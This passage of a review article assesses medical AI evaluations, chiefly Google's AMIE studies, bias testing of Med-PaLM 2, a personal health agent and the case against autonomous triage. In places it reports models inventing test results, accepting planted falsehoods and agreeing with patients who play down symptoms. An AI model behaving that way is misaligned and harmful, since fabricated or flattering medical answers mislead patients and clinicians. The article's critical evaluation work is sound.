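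Yang and colleagues present this as a way for radiologists to steer the model. But a leading phrase might also make it report the same finding on a healthy X-ray, and the paper's two examples cannot rule this out because both come from patients with disease. Any radiology department could test for this problem on MedGemma by giving it a few hundred X-rays, including healthy ones, with several wordings of the same request for each, and counting how often the answer changes.

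## Consultations with patient actors

Doctors have to learn about a new patient by asking questions. Google has tested AMIE's ability to do this mainly with actors who play patients, a method medical schools use to examine students.

### How a remote OSCE works

The students' exam is called the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). At each station, a candidate consults with an actor who has learned a patient's story, and examiners mark the consultation against a prepared scheme. The stories and scheme are the same for every candidate, so their marks can be compared.

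Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) moved this exam to text chat in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Each consultation starts from a scenario pack containing the patient's story, the correct diagnosis, other acceptable diagnoses and notes for the graders. In one sample pack, the patient is coughing up blood, and the notes list the tests a good candidate would order, including a chest X-ray, a CT scan and a bronchoscopy (a camera examination of the airways). They also list the treatments a candidate should know for bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways.

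Each scenario then runs as follows:

1. The actor has two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order. The researchers don't tell the actor which is which.
2. After each chat, AMIE or the doctor submits a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.
3. The actor rates the conversation, for example on empathy and on how well it dealt with the patient's concerns.
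4. Three specialists in the relevant field read both transcripts and both sets of answers, in random order and without knowing the source, and rate them with the scenario pack at hand.

Top-k accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the ranked list. AMIE and the doctors face the same scenarios, so neither has an easier set of cases.

### How Google trained AMIE to interview

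To build AMIE, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned a general model on medical questions, summaries of hospital notes and about 89,000 transcripts of real clinic visits in the United States. Real transcripts are messy and leave out many conditions, so the team also had copies of AMIE practise with one another. One copy played a patient with a given disease, a second played the doctor and a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, which had the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance, and the doctor copy then repeated the consultation with the same patient. After two such rounds, the team used the conversations to train the next version of AMIE. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

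Before sending each message in a live chat, AMIE summarises the symptoms, updates its list of diagnoses and notes what information is missing. It then drafts a reply with further questions and checks the draft for factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

The critic copy rewarded empathy, professionalism and questions that led towards the right diagnosis, which make up much of what the exam assesses. The human doctors had two practice sessions with the chat window, and Tu and colleagues accept that the doctors might have done better with a training programme of their own.

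### The first AMIE study

The study used 159 scenarios: 75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK. Ten doctors and ten actors took part in India, and another ten of each in Canada. The doctors had a median of seven years' experience after residency. A pool of 33 specialists did the grading.

AMIE included the correct diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors did at every list length from one to ten. The doctors listed only 5.36 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage on the longer lists but not when only the top diagnoses were counted. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. As with Med-PaLM 2's eight wins over physicians, the higher ratings on these criteria are not separate findings.

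AMIE had no significant lead on the other two specialist criteria, which were referring the patient for more urgent or in-person care when appropriate and not making things up. Both matter a great deal for safety. In the actors' ratings, the exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 scenarios.

The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), has slightly different figures that still circulate. It covers 149 scenarios and reports AMIE ahead on 28 of the 32 criteria rated by specialists and 24 of the 26 rated by actors. The two additional specialist criteria that showed no clear difference were avoiding inappropriate treatment and recommending suitable follow-up. The *Nature* version has ten more scenarios and uses three specialists per consultation, whereas the preprint seems to have used one.

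AMIE's lead in diagnosis is less secure than its lead in ratings. When Tu and colleagues had a language model compare the lists of diagnoses with the answer key, AMIE's advantage was significant only for lists of four or more. For the first diagnosis alone, the P value was 0.14, compared with 0.0017 when specialists did the grading. The specialists had read the transcripts, so a fluent consultation may have made them more generous towards nearly correct diagnoses. The automated grader may also have been too crude to detect real differences.

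The 20 doctors each handled about eight of the 159 scenarios. The statistical tests treat scenarios as the units, so they take little account of how much the result depends on which doctors took part.

Tu and colleagues then tested whether AMIE was more accurate because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and had it list diagnoses from each. These lists were about as accurate as those from AMIE's own consultations, and both were more accurate than the doctors' lists. So the doctors had collected enough information, and AMIE's advantage in this study was in diagnosing from it, a task closer to answering an exam question than to interviewing a patient. An AI system that listened to a doctor's consultation and suggested diagnoses might provide most of the benefit, though the study didn't test this.

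AMIE's messages were also longer and more structured than the doctors'. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of AMIE's lead on empathy, since a longer reply suggests that someone spent more time on it.

### Published difficult cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in the same issue of *Nature*, used 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of conversations. The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an expert reasons through a puzzling illness before the pathologist gives the diagnosis.

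Twenty US internists took part. For each case, two of them, matched for experience, read the case and listed their diagnoses without help. Then one revised the list with AMIE, and the other with internet search and ordinary references. The doctor using AMIE could also search, but rarely did. A specialist who had the full report, including the answer, graded all the lists without knowing where they came from.

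| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped doctors think of more possible diagnoses but hardly helped them choose among these. Doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first less than one percentage point more often with AMIE than with search.

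The seven-point lead over search in the last column probably understates how much AMIE added. In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis after help and 11 lost it, a net gain of 62 cases or about 21 points. In the search group, 37 gained it and 12 lost it, a net gain of about 8 points. These gains imply that the AMIE group started at about 31% and the search group at about 36%. Both groups had the same cases, so the difference in starting accuracy probably came from which doctor saw which case.

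Doctors with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. In interviews afterwards, doctors explained that they tended to stick to their first list, that their follow-up questions could mislead AMIE, and that AMIE gave them little indication of when it was unsure. They may have stuck to their first list partly because the study required them to commit to one before getting help. In a pilot, AMIE invented test results when some doctors asked about ones that were not in the case. McDuff and colleagues therefore warned doctors in the main study not to do this, but a busy doctor on a ward might forget such a warning.

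The case reports were public, so AMIE could have seen them in training. On the 56 cases with no overlap with the training data, its top-ten accuracy was 55.4%, close to the 59.1% for the full set. With so few cases, the true figure could be 13 points higher or lower, but unaided doctors scored 34.6% on the same cases, well below that range.

It is harder to tell what success on these cases means for medical practice. McDuff and colleagues call them "diagnostic puzzles". Unlike most problems a family doctor sees, each case has a confirmed answer and comes with the relevant facts already selected, as in an exam question. They are "very cautious" about drawing conclusions on AMIE as a standalone tool and don't recommend it for everyday cases on this evidence. The doctors also received no bonus for accuracy, and some may not have tried as hard as they would for a patient.

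General-purpose models have since done well on similar material. On a set of cases that included records of 76 emergency patients in Boston, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the correct diagnosis or a close one about 80% of the time, according to a summary by M3 Global Research. But scores depend heavily on the cases and the marking. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 general-purpose models often did badly on 29 standard cases in an April 2026 study.

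### Managing an illness over three visits

Diagnosing a disease is often easier than managing it, which involves choosing tests and drugs, seeing whether they work and changing the plan. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, built a version of AMIE for disease management with two parts. One part chats with the patient. The other takes up to a minute to write a plan. It selects about six relevant clinical guidelines from a library of 627, drafts four plans and merges them into one that cites its sources.

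The team compared this system with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios in five specialties. Each scenario consisted of three text chats, usually about two days apart, so the patient could return with new information. The actor went through all three visits once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. The scenarios followed British guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice.

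The published version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Specialists rated AMIE non-inferior to the doctors in management reasoning overall. AMIE scored higher than the doctors on how precisely it specified tests and treatments and on how well its plans followed and cited the guidelines.

"Non-inferior" usually means that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any deficit larger than a margin, the most researchers would tolerate, set before the trial. Neither the abstract nor Google's announcement, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026), gives a margin, so readers of either cannot tell how much worse AMIE could have been and still been called non-inferior.

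The non-inferiority margin matters because 100 scenarios leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose specialists approve 90% of AMIE's plans and 90% of the doctors', and the failures occur independently. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then extend 1.96 × √(0.18/100), or about 8 points, on either side of zero. AMIE would be non-inferior with a margin of ten points but not with a margin of five.

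*Nature* also published the referees' comments in a *Peer Review File* (2026). One referee queried a line in the submitted manuscript that gave appropriate follow-up as 100% for AMIE and 98% for doctors, with P < 0.001. Across 100 scenarios, that is a difference of two cases. The manuscript used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the two sides differ and needs at least 11 of them, all in the same direction, to reach P < 0.001. Even counting every visit separately gives only about six. Either the calculation counted several ratings of the same consultation as separate evidence, or it had some other error.

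The same referee pointed out that the doctors worked in India and Canada but the grading used UK guidelines. A Canadian doctor who follows Canadian guidance could lose marks for a good plan. AMIE's higher scores for following the guidelines are therefore weak evidence of better care, especially as AMIE had access to the documents.

Another referee objected that nobody outside the team had validated the main rating scale, and called an example case of a rare adrenal tumour contrived because it presented so obviously. After the authors shared some of the conversations, this referee found one doctor's behaviour "highly questionable" because the doctor had jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions. Colleagues who saw the example were also concerned. A doctor in another scenario behaved normally. Two conversations are too few to show how common the problem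 was, but if the doctors were weak as a group, matching their performance would mean little.

This referee also had a rare chance to try AMIE, and found it slow, with many questions that didn't narrow down the diagnosis, like those of a medical student. In one of the paper's examples, AMIE's internal reasoning about a patient with depression included advice on the symptoms of heart attack and stroke. The authors replied that the error did not reach the final plan. The referee rightly wanted to know how often such errors occur and how often they do reach the plan, since the system would write thousands of plans.

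The study's second part, a drug knowledge test called RxQA, has 600 multiple-choice questions based on the US and UK national drug references. AMIE beat the doctors on the harder questions, and both did better when they could look things up. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also runs AMIE's conversational part, wrote the questions, and pharmacists revised them. A referee still worried that a model may write questions that suit its own knowledge.

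### Video consultations

All these AMIE consultations took place by text, which doctors rarely use for a full consultation. Tu and colleagues chose it because most people use language models that way, and because it put AMIE and the doctors under the same conditions. But they acknowledge that the lack of voice and facial expression may have been unfair to the doctors, and that the results don't represent ordinary practice, even remote practice.

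Google's best answer to the objection is an experiment reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which ten US primary care doctors consulted by video call, as many already do at work.

A video version of AMIE splits its work among three components so that it can reply quickly while still reasoning carefully. The Talker speaks with the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video. The Perception Agent reviews longer stretches and keeps a list of findings, such as a cough at the start of the call. The Planner updates the diagnoses and decides what to ask or examine next. Running the last two in the background cut the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds in an earlier design to 2.6 seconds.

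In 300 consultations, 15 professional actors played 100 new scenarios three times each, once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text and once with a doctor by video. Another 20 primary care doctors graded the consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

| Measure | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first on the list | 91% | 77% |
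| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist, all points | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist, history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist, clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Checklist, treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist, communication | 85% | 68% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for the top three diagnoses. Consultations averaged about nine minutes on both sides, so longer consultations don't explain AMIE's better results.

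This weakens the argument that AMIE beat doctors only because the doctors had to type. It doesn't show how much typing affected their performance, because the main study had no group of doctors consulting by text. Ten doctors, on average 4.5 years out of residency, are also a small sample of the profession, and each accounts for a tenth of the doctors' result if they shared the scenarios evenly.

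The biggest gap was in observation and examination, and it needs careful interpretation. The scenario writers included physical tests that a patient can do on camera, such as holding out both arms to reveal weakness on one side. AMIE systematically guided the actors through these tests, while the doctors often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that doctors are used to examining people in person and that further research should establish which of these tests are worth a patient's time.

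Nagda and colleagues' data suggest that the tests seldom changed the diagnosis in these scenarios, although the doctors lost many points for skipping them. The text version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, was about as accurate as the video version. The researchers say the scenarios may have been too easy to separate the two versions, and they point to earlier research suggesting that the patient's history alone is enough for most outpatient diagnoses. Text AMIE still scored 75% on the whole checklist, seven points above the doctors who could see the patient.

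Because AMIE has no face, the doctors had to turn their cameras off. This kept the comparison even but meant the doctors could not use eye contact or facial expressions. The actors still rated them higher on building rapport and partnership, but not significantly so. However, Google's blog post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), states that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors. It also mentions 30 primary care doctors, but only ten of them held consultations.

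Blinding was weaker than in the text studies because AMIE's synthetic voice is easy to recognise. The study can't separate any resulting bias from the quality of the consultations.

The graders also recorded faults. One actor moved the left knee when AMIE had asked for the right, and AMIE didn't notice. In some cases it failed to warn the patient about dangerous symptoms to watch for. AMIE had worse problems with fine detail in separate automated tests on short clips, scoring 3% on nystagmus (involuntary flickering of the eyes), 24% on tremor and 29% on reading emotional state. Few actors can produce nystagmus on demand, and the study included only conditions that actors can perform, so the consultations didn't test some of AMIE's weakest skills.

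### What a scripted patient leaves out

Actors allow a fair comparison, but they are easier to interview than real patients. An actor knows the whole case history, has no reason to hide part of it and answers the question that was asked. In the first AMIE study, the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who know which details a doctor needs and what to call them.

The conversations in the AMIE study suggest that patient actors give information more easily than real patients do. Both AMIE and the doctors had gathered enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns, whereas the recorded clinic visits in AMIE's training data averaged about 150 turns. Tu and colleagues note that much of this difference comes from typing instead of talking, but some of it is probably the time real patients spend on digressions, other complaints and half-remembered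 dates. If the facts come out easily, a test mostly measures how the candidate uses them, which is where AMIE had its advantage. It is unclear whether AMIE would keep that advantage with patients who are harder to interview.

Tu and colleagues also tested AMIE on more difficult simulated patients, using a language model to play people of different personalities and backgrounds. AMIE coped with most of them but was less accurate with patients who had low English literacy. Google hopes such systems will help people like these, who are also the least likely to write like medical students in a text chat.

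The mix of illnesses is unrealistic too. Only 13 of the 159 scenarios in the first study had no new disease to find, whereas most of a family doctor's diagnostic work is ruling disease out. A system that wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in one in ten healthy people would make about one such mistake in 13 scenarios, too few to notice. In a practice where 800 of 1,000 patients had nothing serious, it would frighten 80 of them and perhaps send them for tests. Tu and colleagues call the shortage of healthy patients an important limitation. In each of their five clinical areas, Nagda and colleagues included patients whose complaints had already cleared up.

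Older people are also largely missing, because they are harder to recruit as actors and less likely to be comfortable with video calls. Nagda and colleagues call patients with several illnesses, or with poor hearing, sight or memory, an essential next group to study. Such patients often take several drugs and may not remember which, so a doctor may need to ask them to fetch the boxes.

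## Where the models fail: incomplete evidence, bias and harmful advice

Patients often leave out the detail that matters most because they don't know that it matters. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman using a triage chatbot, which advises people how urgently they need care. She says she has had a headache since the day before, but doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. The chatbot never asks about these details, which suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, mentions a bleed only when prompted, advises against a lumbar puncture (a test that can reveal one) and recommends routine follow-up.

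An exam question about this woman would include all three details, so a model would only have to recognise the pattern. When the details emerge gradually, the model also has to identify what is missing, choose a question that could reveal it, revise its assessment after the answer and decide when it has enough information to stop. A mistake at any step can affect all the later ones.

### Histories with missing facts

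Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of leading models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the simulated patients disclosed only a fifth of their history, the models reported too little information to decide in 13.8% of consultations, up from 5.2% with a complete history. A doctor with that little information would want to ask more in nearly every case. The models' lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer.

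Picking the most likely diagnosis is a poor rule here because missing a haemorrhage is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan. Suppose it is 500 times as bad. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a haemorrhage is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. A chatbot could be right that 99% of patients like this woman have an ordinary headache and still be wrong to send her home. Top-k accuracy would not reveal the mistake, since the chatbot might well have included haemorrhage in its list of possible diagnoses.

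Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, triaged imagined scenarios written by clinicians. They checked whether it sent people to hospital needlessly or missed emergencies. It failed to escalate half of the emergencies, according to the news report *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that its safety triggers for mental health crises were also inconsistent.

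Written scenarios don't match the mix of emergencies that people bring to a chatbot, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower than half. But missing half is a bad result when clinicians had already written out the complaints. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, advises that chatbots must get much better at asking for details that patients may not know are relevant.

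### Judgements that should change

Hospital doctors reassess their patients as test results come in. In 2024, Hager and colleagues published a test of language models on this kind of work in *Nature Medicine*, using real hospital cases of four common abdominal illnesses. The models, open ones derived from Meta's Llama 2, diagnosed less accurately than physicians, and their answers could change when they received the same information in a different order. These models are several generations old, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

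Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a model's previous assessment affects its next one. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model used the patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. The researchers ran every estimate after the first in two ways, with the current data alone and with the model's previous assessment added to the prompt. They counted the effect as harmful if the previous assessment moved the new estimate further from the patient's actual outcome.

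For the main model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, the previous assessment made 46.2% of the 4,580 later estimates worse, improved 30.3% and left the rest unchanged. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. The split was nearly the same in a second set of 2,000 stays, where the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. In a separate experiment with altered breathing data, a strong deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, but an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. A model that behaves like this could keep rating a recovering patient as high-risk.

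Telling the model to assess the current evidence first did not reduce its error, and warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong increased the error slightly. A rule outside the model let the earlier assessment count only when changes in oxygen levels and other breathing measurements pointed clearly in the same direction. Among the estimates that changed, this cut the harmful share from 60.4% to 46.9%, but the rule used the earlier assessment in only 5.6% of cases, and the resulting estimates were on average no better than those from the current data alone.

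The study's main weakness is that the model was bad at the task even without the earlier assessment, so the results mostly show how a model that predicts poorly uses its own poor predictions. Its AUC was 54.5% without the earlier assessment and 54.1% with it, when guessing gives 50%. Using the current data alone, its Brier score (the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0) was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every patient.

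Some of the extra error may also come from a general upward shift in the estimates. The earlier assessment raised them by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the snapshots, and probably fewer, came within 24 hours of ventilation, so a general increase would make more estimates worse than better.

Zeng and Zhang found net harm in all eight models they tested, including two sizes of MedGemma, but the largest had 32 billion weights and none was proprietary. Larger versions of Qwen and Mistral did better than smaller ones, while the larger MedGemma did slightly worse. There is less evidence on stronger models. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models revised their judgements less well than senior physicians, were overconfident and rarely answered that a new finding changed nothing. Those models are also out of date, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.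 A hospital that lets a model read the model's own earlier notes could test for the problem by repeating Zeng and Zhang's experiment with different earlier estimates.

### Bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers

A model can also give worse answers to some groups of patients than to others. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed Google's method for finding such answers and tried it on Med-PaLM 2. With the help of equity experts and physicians, they defined six kinds of bias:

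- **Inaccuracy for some groups:** an answer about joint health states that young people aren't at risk.
- **Exclusion:** an answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth.
- **Stereotyping:** an answer describes a patient in terms people often apply to that patient's group.
- **Missing social causes:** an answer explains a group's higher cancer mortality by late diagnosis but omits poor access to testing.
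- **Accepting a prejudiced premise:** an answer repeats a slur in the question or leaves it unchallenged.
- **Withholding:** an answer about malaria symptoms is worse for one group than for another.

The team released EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions with 4,619 examples in total. Some sets focus on health disparities in the US or on tropical diseases, and others contain openly prejudiced questions. Physicians and health equity experts rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to all seven sets, though only to a sample of the largest. Members of the public rated one additional mixed set. An answer counted as biased if the rater saw minor or severe bias of any kind.

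Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the EquityMedQA answers, compared with 3.0% of answers to HealthSearchQA, Google's set of common health searches. Physicians found bias in a similar share of the EquityMedQA answers, 14.1%. But on the mixed set, which combined 140 ordinary questions with 100 of the provocative ones, the equity experts found bias in 22.0% of answers and the physicians in 7.8%.

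These rates limit how far the groups can have agreed about individual answers. Even if the experts flagged everything that the physicians flagged, a physician and an expert would still disagree on 14.2% of answers and agree on 85.8%. If they flagged answers independently at their own rates, they would agree on 0.078 × 0.220 + 0.922 × 0.780, or 73.6%. Cohen's kappa, a relative of Randolph's that uses this chance level, could therefore be at most

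κ = (0.858 − 0.736) / (1 − 0.736) ≈ 0.46

The real figure is probably lower, since it is unlikely that the experts flagged every answer that worried a physician.

The definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Noticing that an answer omits the social causes of late diagnosis takes different training from noticing a wrong dose. In direct comparisons of Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM on HealthSearchQA, physicians saw no difference in bias in 96% of pairs, while equity experts saw no difference in about 79%. The equity experts may have been more perceptive or more inclined to see bias, and there is no answer key to determine which. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using raters with different backgrounds, which seems right, but a single "bias rate" depends heavily on who does the rating.

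Both groups of raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' answers more often than to Med-PaLM's. Length may partly explain this, as it did in the physician panels, because a short answer has less room to mention every group the question concerns.

The EquityMedQA rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. A language model wrote more than three-quarters of the collection (3,558 examples) using Med-PaLM 2's earlier failures. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but it would make Med-PaLM 2 look worse than a model with different weaknesses.

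Two of the sets test whether an answer changes with the patient's identity. They contain 323 pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as race, gender, income or location. Raters compare the two answers and decide whether any difference is medically justified. Haemophilia, for example, is a reasonable suspicion in a boy who bruises easily but unlikely in a girl. Because the questions are public, outsiders can run the same pairs on any current model.

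### Google's personal health agent

Google's newest consumer health system combines three components that run on Gemini 2.0 models. One analyses fitness tracker data, one supplies medical knowledge with the help of web searches, and one coaches the user. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) reported that the system did better than plain Gemini on most tasks. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported safety gaps in 17% of summaries.

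That figure comes from a test of the medical component alone. It wrote health summaries for 30 volunteers from their questionnaires, tracker data and blood tests, and five physicians graded each summary. They did not count gaps. They judged how much harm could result if the person believed the summary and acted on it. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, give the scale:

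| Grade | Meaning | Share in the *Nature* article |
|---|---|---|
| None | No harm expected | 83% (none or minimal) |
| Mild | Temporary harm that may need treatment but not a hospital stay | 15% |
| Moderate | Serious but reversible harm, possibly with a hospital stay | 2% (moderate and severe together) |
| Severe | Permanent injury or death | |

The percentages must be shares of the 150 grades, because 2% of 30 summaries would be less than one summary. About three grades therefore indicated possible moderate or severe harm, and about 22 indicated possible mild harm. The *Nature* article doesn't state whether several physicians were worried about the same few summaries or single physicians were worried about many. The number of summaries that worried at least one physician could be as low as about five if the physicians always agreed, or as high as 25 if they rarely did.

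The agent was better than plain Gemini at selecting what to include. Physicians judged that 96.4% of its summaries highlighted the most important findings, against 73.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rated 65% useful, against 30%. But it was no more accurate. In the preprint, 72.7% of grades for the agent and 75.0% for plain Gemini confirmed that everything in the summary was correct and matched the source data, a difference that could easily be chance. Graders therefore found at least one error, such as calling a normal blood value high, in more than a quarter of the agent's grades, and most of these errors must have seemed harmless.

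The *Nature* article's results section gives harm figures only for the agent, so they don't show whether it was safer than plain Gemini. The preprint describes the agent's safety profile as "highly favorable", while the *Nature* article calls the potential harm non-trivial. Heydari and colleagues present the system as a prototype for wellness, not triage. They want future versions to detect high-risk questions and either refuse them or refer them to a clinician.

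The same component was also tested on 1,511 people's own descriptions of their recent symptoms, without being able to ask them questions. It ranked the diagnosis each person eventually received first in 46.1% of cases and in its top ten in 84.5%.

### Invented facts and omitted advice

Heydari and colleagues also had 17 members of the public check answers to 50 health questions, clicking on each cited source to see whether it contained the statistics in the answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro on its own passed this check in 38.7% of grades, and the agent passed in 96.9%. Broken links also counted as failures, so not every failed answer contained an invented number. Access to search tools seems to fix most of this problem, but an answer can still give bad advice when its numbers are correctly cited.

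In other tests, researchers give the model a false fact and see how it responds, or check its answers for bad or missing advice. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* covers a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok on topics prone to misinformation.

| Test | What counted as a failure | How often | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, prompts with an invented laboratory value, sign or disease | Reasoning built on the invention | 50% to 82% | Sivanathan and colleagues |
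| 10,932 questions, with and without a plausible falsehood | Wrong answer | Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% | Sivanathan and colleagues |
| Nine models, prompts containing medical misinformation | Accepting the misinformation | 32% of the original prompts | eMarketer |
| Popular chatbots, common medical questions | Inaccurate or misleading answer | 19.6%, and about 30% more lacked context | HealthDay |
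| 4,249 management decisions | Potential for severe harm | Up to 22.2% of cases | Sivanathan and colleagues |

Averaging these figures or reading them as everyday failure rates would be a mistake, because the researchers chose difficult material and each team defined failure differently. The planted-fact tests measure how readily a model accepts an error, not how often it invents one. Accepting errors matters in hospitals, where a false statement in one document can spread to others. In one test, a discharge note advised patients bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as routine guidance.

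The 22.2% figure is the highest that the researchers found, and Sivanathan and colleagues give no rate for physicians facing the same decisions, so it doesn't show that models are more dangerous than doctors. Omissions, where the model failed to recommend something the patient needed, made up 76.6% of the errors, so checks that look only for false statements will miss most of the harm. A patient can sometimes look up a strange claim, but has no way of noticing that a necessary test is missing. Omitted diagnoses were also common among the harmful recommendations of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics.

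Harm also depends on how people use the answer. The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked medical chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Its reasons included chatbots confidently giving wrong diagnoses, recommending unnecessary tests and inventing body parts. The ranking is an expert judgement about which risks deserve attention, not an estimate of how many people chatbots have harmed.

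### The case against autonomous triage

In July 2026, Sivanathan and colleagues drew on many of these results to argue against letting models triage patients without a clinician. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Atman Labs. They accept that models have enough medical knowledge, but object that training rewards a model for producing probable text and pleasing users. Neither goal reflects how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to order a needless scan. A model can therefore agree with a patient who plays down a symptom, or answer confidently when it has too little information.

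They also argue that published studies tend to exclude the patients who would expose these faults. One example is a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. That figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a set threshold. In the excluded cases, the rate was 87.0%. The study also left out patients with several unrelated problems or no reasonably definite diagnosis.

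However, the confidence threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. The system's confidence was a useful signal here, and passing uncertain cases to a clinician is part of what the critics ask for. The exclusion of ambiguous patients is the stronger objection, because those are the patients a triage service most needs to handle safely.

The argument from training is weaker, since developers can build a system to ask questions, as Google did with AMIE. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to describe their symptoms to one of five experimental agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agents that interviewed people systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead. Sivanathan and colleagues cite this result themselves, and note that the agents' lists of possible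 diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. They also cite a study in which prompting models to ask for more information lowered accuracy by up to 11.3%, so the way a system asks matters. *SymptomAI* covered everyday illness, not rare emergencies, and did not confirm the diagnoses clinically.

Results for newer models are mixed. On emergency department cases, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians overall but was not significantly more likely to list dangerous conditions among its possible diagnoses. Critics treat this as a warning, though it is also consistent with the model being as safe as the physicians on that measure. The model worked from notes that physicians had written, so it did not have to gather the facts itself.

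Models still have trouble recognising questions they cannot answer. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which almost no model could do this, and GPT-6 Sol still had this weakness on MetaMedQA in September 2026. This is the best current evidence for the critics' view, although a model taking a multiple-choice exam cannot ask for the missing fact.

Google tested its AI co-clinician by voice and video in 120 simulated visits, with ten doctors playing the patients in 20 scenarios. It beat GPT-5.4 but trailed experienced physicians, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. AMIE beat the doctors in its own video study, but they were fairly junior. That may explain some of the difference, though the tests differed in other ways too.

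The evidence better supports the claim that nobody has shown autonomous triage to be safe than the claim in the paper's subtitle that the models "Are Not Yet Safe". Sivanathan and colleagues propose a test that could help decide between the two, in which simulated patients would withhold facts in a controlled way and the scoring would penalise missed emergencies heavily and needless referrals lightly. Researchers would first have to show that the simulated patients resemble real ones and that test scores predict real patients' outcomes. The penalty for needless referrals is essential because a chatbot could otherwise avoid missing any haemorrhage, and so score well, by sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

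## AMIE with real patients in a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic described their symptoms to AMIE a few days before an appointment, in Google's first test of AMIE in a working clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported the results as a preprint in March, and *The Lancet* published it in October.

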